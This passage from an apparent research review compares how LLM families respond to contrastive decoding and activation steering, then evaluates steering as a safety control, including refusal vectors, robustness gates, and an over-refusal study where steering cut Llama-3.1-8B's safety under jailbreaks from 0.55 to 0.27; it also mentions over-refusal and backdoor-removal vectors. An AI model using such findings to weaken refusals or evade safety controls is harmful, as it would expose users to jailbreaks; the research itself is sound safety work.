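It is less clear which families are the most overconfident, because the two sets of counts in the table rank the models differently even though they cover the same questions. Confident errors grew most in Qwen3-8B in the main results, but in the separate counts they grew most in Llama-3.1-8B and least in the two Qwen models.

The calibration errors conflict too. In the separate results, Qwen3-8B has an ECE of 0.268 on PopQA and 0.215 on TriviaQA. If the bins are the same, pooling the two sets of questions can't produce an ECE above 0.268, but the main result is 0.400. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest ECE of the instruction-tuned models in the main results, but a higher ECE than Mistral-7B and both Qwen models in the separate results. Huang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Post-training increased overconfidence in both sets of results, but neither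 is a reliable basis for ranking the families.

Other measurements give conflicting orders. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators and fitted the temperature that best calibrated each one. A temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, and the values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models chose outcomes at random with given probabilities. Post-training moved their choices further from the requested probabilities, by 0.15 in Llama, 0.26 in Mistral and 0.34 in Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama looks the most affected on the first task and the least on the second, so an explanation based on calibration would need measurements from the same task as the intervention.

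### DoLa and confident errors

Huang and colleagues also tested five ways to reduce confident errors without retraining: DoLa, a prompt inviting the model to say it doesn't know, a request to check its answer, a vote among several sampled answers, and abstaining when entropy is high. Entropy, −Σ p·ln p, is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Among methods that kept at least 97% of confident right answers, the best removed 8.3% of confident errors in Mistral-7B, 7.7% in Qwen3-8B, 7.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8% in a Tülu 3 model.

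DoLa's results differed sharply between Mistral and Qwen. Each model in the next table had about 600 confident errors and about 600 confident right answers. The net gain is the number of errors removed minus the number of right answers lost.

| Model | ECE | Net gain, ordinary decoding | Net gain, DoLa | Right answers kept, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.378 | +21 | +34 | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.262 | +17 | +14 | 99.0% |
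| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 | +3 | −83 | 80.5% |

Ordinary decoding shows a net gain because some answers changed when the models ran again, presumably due to small differences in the set-up. Relative to that control, DoLa gained 13 answers in Mistral, lost 3 in Llama and lost 86 in Qwen. Mistral and Qwen had similar calibration errors in the main results but opposite outcomes, and the better-calibrated Llama did no better than Mistral. Calibration error therefore doesn't predict where DoLa helped, although three models are a very small sample.

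The choice of layer is a more likely cause. This version of DoLa subtracted 0.2 times the logits of one fixed layer, two before the last, whereas the original method selects a layer for each token. Mistral's top token usually stopped changing by layer 27 or 28 of 32, so layer 30 already predicted the same token as the output, and subtracting a fraction of its logits changed little. Qwen's top token usually didn't stop changing until layer 35 of 36, so layer 34 could still differ greatly from the output, and subtracting its logits could promote tokens unrelated to the answer.

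A separate test on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers supports this explanation. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting 0.2 times the logits of layer 35 kept only 1% of the right answers. Subtracting the logits of layer 24 at the same strength kept all of them, as did a normalised version of the subtraction at layer 35. The model and its calibration were the same in all three runs.

Huang and colleagues' formula also has no plausibility constraint. Nearly every token in these short, confident answers has a probability above 0.91, so the constraint's usual cut-off of 0.1 would have kept those tokens and prevented most of the damage in Qwen. It would also have kept most confident errors in every model. Confidence can therefore explain why contrastive decoding has no effect, but not why it helped Mistral and harmed Qwen here.

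Many of these errors would be hard to correct even without a cut-off, because the right answer scored far below the chosen one. The gap between their first tokens averaged 9.8 logits in Mistral and 10.4 in Qwen. At a strength of 0.2, DoLa could close a gap of 9.8 only if the earlier layer favoured the wrong token over the right one by more than 49 logits. On PopQA, the right token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. These models often seem to lack the needed information, which lowering their confidence would not supply.

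A prompt inviting Qwen to say it didn't know had much more effect than changing its logits. The prompt removed 74.8% of Qwen's confident errors, compared with 7.8% of Mistral's and 5.0% of Llama's. It also removed 35% of Qwen's right answers and so failed the 97% requirement, though some users would accept that loss. A model with high token probabilities can evidently still respond to some interventions.

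Overconfidence from post-training also can't explain differences that already exist between base models. Da Silva and colleagues seem to have used base models in their ten-model test of DoLa. Without DoLa, their Llama 2 7B scored 0.29 on MC1. *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports 28.7% for the base version and 37.6% for the chat version. If the other nine were base models too, DoLa's uneven results must have some other cause.

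### Peaked probabilities and stronger settings

The best evidence that confidence affects an intervention comes from a method for controlling the format of answers. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, used a small separate model to estimate how likely each possible next token was to lead to a correctly formatted answer. They then multiplied the language model's probability for each token w by that estimate, raised to a power γ:

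p(w) ∝ p_model(w) · p_format(w)^γ

A setting of γ = 1 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B needed γ = 2 because the weaker setting didn't change their output enough. Deng and colleagues measured next-token entropy on 100 answers to GSM8K math problems and found it much lower in both Qwen models than in Llama.

The formula shows why lower entropy would have this effect. Suppose a token is 20 times as likely as the model's first choice to lead to the right format. At γ = 1, this adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the token's score relative to the first choice. The token then overtakes the first choice if it trailed by 2.5 logits, but not if it trailed by 5, in which case γ would have to be above 1.67.

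With these settings, the method produced the right format every time in all three models and raised accuracy over ordinary prompting by 2.9 points in Llama, 5.0 in Qwen2.5 and 1.2 in Qwen3. The same procedure worked across the models but needed different settings. The result is also about how peaked the probabilities are rather than how well calibrated they are. Qwen3-8B got 90.5% of these problems right with ordinary prompting, compared with Llama's 82.3%, so some of its extra confidence may be justified.

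How peaked a model's output distribution is also varies within families. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that average entropy on tokens that carry meaning was 0.57 in the smaller of two Gemma 4 models and 0.27 in the larger. It was 0.46 in Qwen3-8B, 0.48 in Qwen3-32B, and 0.89 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. An engineer would therefore need to measure each model's entropy before choosing an intervention strength for it.

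### Varying the contrast with confidence

If fixed settings fail because confidence varies, adjusting the contrast to the model's confidence should make its effects more similar across families. Two methods make this adjustment, but neither has been given the test needed to show whether it has this result.

Lee and colleagues give the expert and the amateur weights that change at every token. For each model they compute an energy, E = ln Σ_u exp(z_u) + ℓ, where ℓ is a running total of the logits of the tokens chosen so far. The weights are w_expert = E_expert / (E_expert + E_amateur) and the equivalent for the amateur, and the new logits are

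z = 2·w_expert·z_expert − w_amateur·z_amateur

Weighting models by energy treats high energy as high confidence. But adding 5 to every logit raises the energy by at least 5 without changing any probability, so two models with identical probabilities can receive different weights. Energy is therefore a doubtful way to compare confidence between families, whose logits may have different overall levels.

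The method was tested only on Llama models and medical models derived from them. The next table gives MC1 scores on TruthfulQA.

| Expert and amateur | Expert alone | Fixed contrast | Energy-weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B and 7B | 37.8 | 28.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3B and 1B | 36.8 | 44.4 | 50.1 |

The fixed contrast lowered the score by 9.6 points in Llama 2 and raised it by 7.6 in Llama 3.2. With energy weighting, the changes were +0.2 and +13.4. The difference between the two generations shrank only from 17 points to 13, so energy weighting mostly raised the scores of both. Even this small narrowing is uncertain, because the Llama 2 results for the expert alone and for the fixed contrast come from an earlier paper.

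In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the contrast only where the model is unusually unsure, meaning that its confidence at a token falls into the lowest part of its recent range. The amateur is the same model with its most confident recent tokens replaced by meaningless placeholders. A relative threshold suits comparisons between families because a model with peaked probabilities might never reach a fixed threshold, but its confidence still has a lowest part of its range.

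On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, the method raised Qwen3's accuracy from 63.8% to 67.9% at 4B, from 67.9% to 71.7% at 8B and from 68.8% to 73.8% at 14B. These figures are for the best of four threshold settings at each size. The setting that was best for the 4B and 14B models raised the 8B model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, such differences could easily be due to chance. All the models were Qwen models or distilled versions of them, so the results can't show whether the method narrows gaps between families.

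This approach also depends on low confidence being a sign of error, which is separate from calibration. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that instruction tuning made two families of coding models more certain about programs that failed. In one of them, DeepSeek-Coder, tuning also made uncertainty a slightly better guide to which programs would fail. In Huang and colleagues' data, even among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, a random error had higher final-layer entropy than a random right answer 69% of the time in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, where chance would be 50%. A relative threshold could use that difference, but it would still miss many confident errors.

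### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have changed calibration alone and then measured an intervention's effect in several families. A researcher could do this with temperature scaling, by fitting a temperature for each instruction-tuned model and then running contrastive decoding with both the original and the rescaled logits, at the same cut-off and strength. If overconfidence causes the differences between families, rescaling should make the effects more similar across families. Li and colleagues adjusted the amateur model's temperature, but they did so to control which faults the contrast penalised.

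The experiment would need a control for the cut-off, because dividing the expert's logits by a temperature T lets through the same tokens as changing the cut-off from β to β^T. With β = 0.1, the temperatures of 2.7 and 9.0 in *Safety-Flag* would correspond to cut-offs of about 0.002 and one in a billion. The control run should keep the original logits and only lower the cut-off. If that worked just as well, better calibration would not be needed. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa with a cut-off of 0, and most of their models still gained nothing.

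A single temperature may also be too crude. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it corrected overconfidence only partly and made Llama-3.1's calibration worse. Adjusting each token's logit separately reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error to 0.08, compared with 0.31 when all tokens shared one adjustment. But separate adjustments can change which answer ranks first, so the experiment would no longer change only calibration.

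### Why steering depends less on calibration

Calibration matters less directly for activation steering, because steering acts before the model computes its logits. Suppose the desired answer trails another by 4 logits and each unit of steering strength narrows the gap by 2, so the two answers tie at a strength of 2. If post-training only doubled all the logits, the gap would be 8 and each unit would narrow it by 4. Under greedy decoding, steering would therefore still change the answer at a strength of 2.

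Overconfidence can still make steering look weaker. At a strength of 1, the desired answer in this example has a probability of 12% with the original logits and 2% with the doubled ones. A study that measures probabilities could therefore find a difference between two models that switch answers at the same strength. Measuring logits would instead make the overconfident model look more steerable, because its steerability in logits per unit would double. Comparing the strength at which each model's answer changes avoids both problems.

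Real post-training does more than multiply the logits, but it can preserve the information that steering relies on. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B's activations to separate confident right answers from confident errors. At layer 24, the classifiers ranked a right answer above an error 78% of the time before DPO and 79% after ten passes of DPO, although the model's calibration had become much worse.

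Steering can even correct overconfidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along a confidence direction improved the calibration of the confidence models stated in words. Directions from base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions of all three families tested, though the effect was stronger in some families than in others.

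## Do training recipes explain the differences?

Post-training has effects besides overconfidence, and some of them could change how a model responds to an intervention. Comparing Llama with Qwen cannot isolate these effects because the two families also differ in architecture and pretraining. Comparing models that share an architecture but were trained differently is a better test.

### One architecture, two kinds of post-training

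*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, compares two models that descend from the same Llama base model. Meta made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by instruction tuning, and DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 questions that invite 11 kinds of biased judgement, such as ignoring how common something is. The lure rate is the share of answers that show the bias the question invites.

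Liu and Sreedhar trained a linear probe on activations recorded before the model began to answer, scaled the probe's direction to length 1, and added it continuously while the model wrote. On three kinds of question where the models were vulnerable, Llama's lure rate fell steadily by 37.5 percentage points, from 69% at a strength of −5 to 31% at +5, and every output stayed coherent. R1-Distill's rate varied by about 5 points with no trend. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers in R1-Distill, including the one where the probe worked best.

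R1-Distill still had biases to correct. Its lure rate over all 470 questions was 25.5%, compared with Llama's 33.2%, and it remained highly vulnerable on some kinds of question. In other models, training had removed almost all of the behaviour. The instruction-tuned variant of OLMo 3 32B has a lure rate of 19.6%, while the reasoning variant has a rate of 0.4%, or about two questions in 470. A vector meant to reduce bias would seem useless in the reasoning variant because hardly any bias is left.

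### Decodable but not controllable

The probe could still tell the two kinds of example apart in R1-Distill, even though adding its direction did not control the answers. A behaviour is decodable if a probe with direction w gives different scores w·h to activations with and without it. It is controllable along w if adding w changes the output. Let g be the gradient of the gap between two answers' logits, which lists how much the gap grows when each number in the activation increases by one. For a small strength α,

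change in gap ≈ α · (g · w)

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the probe uses only the first, so w = (1, 0). If the later layers base the answer only on the second number, g might be (0, 2). Then g·w = 0, so adding w has no effect, however accurate the probe is. If g is (1.5, 2) in another model, adding the same vector raises the logit by 1.5 per unit of strength. Post-training could therefore make a direction useless for steering by changing how later layers use it, without erasing any information.

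Liu and Sreedhar do not claim to have shown that this happened. They limit their conclusion to a fixed probe direction of length 1 and do not rule out strengths adjusted to the model, vectors that change as the reasoning proceeds, steering at many layers, or nonlinear methods.

The steering may have been too weak. Liu and Sreedhar also steered R1-Distill only while it wrote its final answer and again saw no effect, but the model's predictions on the prompt had barely changed, so that test is weak evidence. Another of DeepSeek's distilled models does respond to steering at higher strengths. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B away from rechecking its own work, also with a vector of length 1. When they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, the model solved 18.2% of math problems without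 steering, 19.2% at a strength of 1 and 42.6% at a strength of 100. Qwen models usually have longer activations than Llama models, so a strength of 100 may not suit R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the result shows that steering can work on a reasoning-distilled model.

Probe directions can also be poor steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker compared the best probe for truthfulness with the difference of means in three models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. This result alone does not explain why a probe direction worked in Llama and failed in R1-Distill, but the gap between the two kinds of direction might be wider in R1-Distill. Repeating the Llama and R1-Distill experiment with a difference of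 means would test that.

Timing could matter too. Liu and Sreedhar trained their probe on activations from before the model wrote its reasoning. They found that a linear probe separated the examples better at some points in the reasoning than at others. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal in the same distilled model depends partly on its chain of thought, which weakens simple steering.

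Some of the difference may come from the chat template rather than the weights. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning, depending on the template. Liu and Sreedhar found that the activation patterns their probe relied on did not carry over from one mode to the other. The weights were identical in both modes, so the template must have caused the change. R1-Distill and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also use different templates, which makes it harder to attribute their different responses to training.

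Steering can also fail in models without reasoning training. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes attempts to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A fixed vector raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% in a Llama model with 1 billion weights but was ineffective in Llama 3.2 3B and one Qwen 2.5 model, and none of the three is a reasoning model.

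### Moving vectors between related models

Researchers can also see what training changes by taking a vector that works in one model and inserting it into a related model with the same dimensions. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors made by reinforcement learning. They added a vector at every layer, with all values initially zero, and trained only these vectors by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 42.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly as high as when they trained all of the model's weights.

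They then swapped vectors among base, instruction-tuned and math versions of the same models. In the table, 1 means the same gain as from vectors trained on the receiving model, 0 means no gain, and a negative number means accuracy fell.

| Receiving model | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
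| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.74 | 1 | – |

The 7B instruct model kept about half of the gain with vectors from the base model but got worse with vectors from the math model. Architecture cannot explain this difference, because the models within each group share the same one. Training does affect how well vectors transfer between models, but the method for making the vectors worked in every model, so these results don't show that training made any of them hard to steer.

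In all three groups, base vectors worked better in instruct models than instruct vectors did in base models. One possible reason is that vectors trained on a base model have to produce behavior that instruction tuning would otherwise produce. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. If a model already begins its solutions well, vectors trained on it would not need to change how it begins, so they would not give a base model this benefit. Sinii and colleagues did not test this explanation.

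Zhuang and colleagues' vector against rechecking also worked, at the same layer and strength, in Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which were both made by further training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, steering raised accuracy from 60.8% to 78.4% in the original model, from 66.2% to 81.6% in Nemotron and from 72.6% to 81.2% in DeepScaleR. It also cut the number of words associated with rechecking by 73%, 48% and 59% respectively. The token limit probably enlarges the accuracy gains, since shorter reasoning is more likely to finish in time, but the drop in rechecking is a direct sign that the vector still worked.

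A steering vector can therefore still work after reinforcement learning. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared architecture and similar training data, and leave open whether the vector would work in less closely related families. They did not fit new vectors to the two related models, so we do not know what fraction of a newly fitted vector's effect the original achieves.

Their experiment also shows how a noisy vector can make a model seem unresponsive. An earlier method built the vector from every paragraph that contained words like "wait" or "verify". Zhuang and colleagues reran the model from 541 such points and found only 36 where it rechecked its work in at least eight of ten attempts. The earlier method's vector raised DeepScaleR's accuracy by 2.6 points, while a vector built from the 36 reliable examples, with some question-specific content removed, raised it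 by 8.6.

### Moving vectors between unrelated models

Transferring vectors between unrelated families requires a learned map between their activations. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) showed that such maps could transfer vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). Later results were mixed, and the largest test so far suggests that the text used to fit the map explains much of the variation.

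Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. For each pair they fitted a linear map and used it to carry over a refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then added this direction while the receiving model answered harmless requests. Recovery compares the resulting refusal rate E with the rate produced by the receiving model's own direction:

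recovery = (E_carried − E_unsteered) / (E_own − E_unsteered)

If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests without steering, 92% with its own direction and 50% with the carried direction, recovery is (50 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 53%. The table shows average recovery for refusal and for a second direction, which is used to identify the true answer to a TruthfulQA question from the activations without changing the model.

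| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task | 102% | 98% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% |
| Math problems only | 2% | 15% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. A map fitted to math problems fails because the problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so they contain almost no information about where the other model represents it. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised recovery to 102%. This may also explain why some language-steering vectors failed to transfer between two Gemma models, since transfer tended to be worse for languages rarer in web text.

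With task prompts included, recovery was 102% both within and across families. A direction from the 1B Llama model also worked in the 70B one, with 101% recovery. The 102% figure is weaker evidence of shared structure than it appears because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who has those harmful and harmless prompts can compute a refusal direction directly in the receiving model. The 54% figure from ordinary questions is a better measure of how much unrelated models have in common, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 70%.

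Sadeghi and Becker also fitted their maps on neutral text. The truthfulness and sentiment vectors they carried from one model to another had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. The maps predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

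The similarity between families already exists before post-training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports tests on 56 pairs of base models from different families, using vectors that make a model more likely to write a particular word and words related to it. When a vector was moved into another model with a single rotation, its effects on about 2,500 other words had a correlation of 0.78 with the effects of that model's own vector. With the best linear map, the correlation was 0.85. These correlations compare the pattern of effects, so they do not show that the moved vectors were as strong as the model's own.

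Other tests were less favourable. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested moving whole activation states, rather than single directions, between small Qwen, Phi, Mistral and T5 models, and concludes that success depended on the architecture. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites Agarwal's study of 20 model pairs, in which vectors carried over from the other model succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. Because the models' own vectors barely beat the baseline, there was little effect to transfer.

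Armstrong and colleagues conclude that family, size and type of training matter little compared with the text used to fit the map. That conclusion applies to vector transfer among models that can be steered, because their averages leave out any model that its own direction fails to steer. None of the 11 models is a reasoning model. For refusal, they left out Mistral-7B, whose own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless requests. Without steering, it refused only 9% of harmful prompts, while the other ten models refused between 64% and 95%. Perhaps Mistral's developers did little to train refusal, in which case a vector had little to strengthen. A training recipe could therefore determine whether steering works by shaping which behaviours the model has.

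The ten remaining models also needed different strengths. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the lowest strength at which a model's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless requests. That strength ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 times the typical length of the activation, and from 0.1 to 0.4 times among the three Gemma 2 models. An engineer therefore could not rely on a model's family to choose the strength, even as a multiple of activation length.

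### One correction with opposite effects

Training also seems to affect how models respond to interventions that change only their context. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, tested models that complete tasks over several turns by calling software tools, such as a function that books a flight. When a model stopped without calling a tool, a program deleted its last message, added a record of what the tools had done, and told the model to try again. The program did this at most once per turn.

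On 200 conversations that required tool use, this correction raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 48.5% to 60.0% and lowered ToolACE-2-8B's from 50.0% to 29.0%. Both changes are well beyond what chance would produce in a sample of that size. Accuracy changed by three points or less in the other four models tested. On another 200 conversations with longer contexts, Qwen3-8B gained 6.0 points and ToolACE-2-8B lost 21.5.

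The correction helps a model that stops too early and can harm one that stops at the right time. Qwen3-8B often used the second attempt to finish the task. ToolACE-2-8B had already called tools in every conversation, and the second attempt added a call that spoiled a correct result. GPT-5.4 received the correction at the end of every turn, but its accuracy barely changed. Similarly, in visual contrastive decoding, pushing answers towards "yes" helped only models that answered "yes" too rarely.

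Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing the right kind of action for the situation: calling a tool, asking for missing information, refusing, or asking for confirmation. They distinguish this from the calibration of probabilities, so their results do not bear on whether overconfidence explains the differences between families.

One paper attributes the models' behavior mainly to training data and post-training, because size mattered much less than family. When a request lacked a necessary detail, Qwen3-8B asked for it in 84.0% of conversations and Hammer-2.1-7B in 0.5%. Among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this rate varied by only 5.5 percentage points.

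Three of the models allow a closer comparison because their developers all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it further to use tools. The table shows how often each asked for a missing detail, how often it refused when the necessary tool was unavailable, and how the correction changed its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did not apply the correction to the original Llama model.

| Model | Asked for missing detail | Refused when tool was missing | Effect of correction |
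|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 41.0% | not tested |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 39.0% | 12.5% | −21.0 points |
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5% | 10.0% | +3.0 points |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | near zero |

All three versions asked and refused less often than the original. They also responded differently to the correction, although they share the same architecture, pretraining and instruction-tuned starting model. This is better evidence that training has an effect than the comparison between ToolACE and Qwen, which differ in all three respects. But it does not show which stage of the later training was responsible, and Zhao and colleagues state that their method cannot identify it.

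### Separating data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Training recipes can differ in several ways at once. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, differ in the training questions, who or what wrote the answers, how long the answers were, the training method and the template. Developers rarely publish enough detail to separate the effects of these factors, and few release the checkpoints between stages.

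The Tülu 3 series, in which Huang and colleagues measured growing overconfidence, is one of the exceptions. Researchers could steer its checkpoints from each stage of post-training to see when the response to steering changes. This would extend the earlier OLMo test, which covered only pretraining. But each stage uses different data and builds on the one before, so even a sudden change after reinforcement learning could be due to the new data.

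*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) comes closer to the necessary comparison. It covers three ways of making reasoning models: fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a reasoning model. On ordinary prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text 20.3% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the instruction-tuned baseline. Models made in the other two ways were further from that baseline. But the distilled models' rate of stereotyping was 10.5%, more than double the baseline of 4.9%. Different training methods can evidently preserve different behaviours, but the paper measures only the models' behaviour, not how they respond to steering.

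A full ablation would train several versions of one model, changing one factor at a time. Four comparisons would separate the main candidates.

| Factor | Two versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Training questions | Both imitate the same stronger model, one on math problems and one on general requests |
| Written reasoning | Both imitate the same stronger model on the same questions, one with its reasoning and one with only its final answers |
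| Distillation | Both imitate long reasoning on the same questions, one from a stronger model and one from a copy of itself trained by reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | One learns by reinforcement learning, and the other imitates the answers that the first one wrote |

The last comparison is needed because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so the data changes along with the method. If a copy of the model trained only to imitate those answers becomes just as hard to steer, the difficulty comes from the text rather than the reward.

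Researchers would have to refit the steering vector for each version and search again for the best layer and relative dose, using the same template. They should also test the starting model's vector in each version, to distinguish a model that has become hard to steer from one that only needs a new vector. Training each version more than once would show how much steerability varies by chance.

To find out whether training explains the differences between families, researchers would need to repeat all of this with base models from two families, such as Llama and Qwen. If post-training is the main cause, a Llama and a Qwen model with the same post-training should respond more alike than two Llama models with different post-training. The opposite should hold if architecture or pretraining matters more.

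## Tests of interventions as safety controls

Until researchers run those comparisons, a company that replaces its model cannot tell from the new model's training whether an old control will still work, so it has to test the control again. Many steering studies search for a new layer and strength for each behaviour, but a company usually sets a control once and leaves it running on all user input. The most relevant tests for companies therefore fix the layer and strength first, then look for failures and side effects.

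### One setting and three gates

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, the researchers used calibration questions to choose a layer, a vector and a strength for each model and steering method, then kept all three for every later test. The chosen strength, which they call the operating point, was 1 for contrastive activation addition (CAA) in all four models. For the other three methods, it was 20 in the Llama 2 and Qwen models and 2 in Gemma-7B, so a strength copied from those models to Gemma would have been ten times too high.

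Each fixed setting then had to pass three gates. In the table, P is the average probability the steered model gives to the answer showing the target behaviour.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | P of at least 0.70, a rise in P of at least 0.15, a rise in accuracy of at least 5 points, and a variance between questions of at most 0.020 |
| Utility | A loss of at most 2 points on four tests of general ability |
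| Robustness | P of at least 80% of its normal value in the worst of six altered conditions |

The altered conditions include a translation into Chinese, new labels for the answer options, an instruction that conflicts with the steering, and a vector built from a tenth of the examples.

On questions about hallucination, the effect of CAA varied widely between models. It raised accuracy, the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer, from 0.58 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.72 to 0.88 in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B accuracy rose only from 0.52 to 0.56, and in Llama-2-13B-Chat it stayed at 0.58. These scores are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that the test had 50 questions, so Qwen's gain would be two questions.

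The largest gain is the most doubtful, because all 15 hallucination figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat are identical to its figures for accepting correction, which suggests a copying error. Another method's results add to the doubt, since its accuracy on hallucination is implausibly higher with a vector built from a tenth of the examples (0.73) than with one built from all of them (0.28). The difference between Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat does not depend on these figures.

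For refusal, the researchers put two methods through all three gates: CAA and ITI, which takes its direction from a trained classifier.

| Model and method | P before and after | Change in general ability (points) | Worst retention of P | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% | Utility |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% | None |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% | Utility |
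| Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% | Utility |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% | None |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% | Utility, robustness |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% | None |

All eight combinations failed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. This is partly because the control gate requires the probability of refusal to rise by 0.15, so a model that starts above 0.85 could never pass, however safe it was. The two Llama models started fairly high and gained too little, while Gemma-7B gained enough but still ended below 0.70. In the utility results, CAA preserved general ability in all four models, while ITI reduced it in all four.

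The robustness gate is harder to interpret. The worst condition for most combinations was an encoded version of the question, which lowered P to between 0.46 and 0.51 in every model, about what guessing between two answer options would give. A model that guesses retains 65% (0.5/0.77) of a clean score of 0.77, but 86% of a clean score of 0.58, so Gemma-7B passed mainly because its clean score was low. The stress tables list no scores for unsteered models, so the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions even without steering. Without that condition, seven of the eight combinations would have passed the gate.

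Activation logs can show that a program is adding the intervention vector, but not whether the control works. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI shifted activations more consistently on encoded questions than on normal ones (the average cosine with the mean shift rose from 0.60 to 0.91), yet P fell from 0.75 to 0.49. Confirming that the control works therefore requires checking the model's answers.

### Side effects on other safeguards

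A control can also achieve its goal but weaken another safeguard. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods to make four instruction-tuned models answer more of these requests. The training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the steering vectors would preserve those refusals. For each model, Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones on validation data.

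The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors. Safety is one minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
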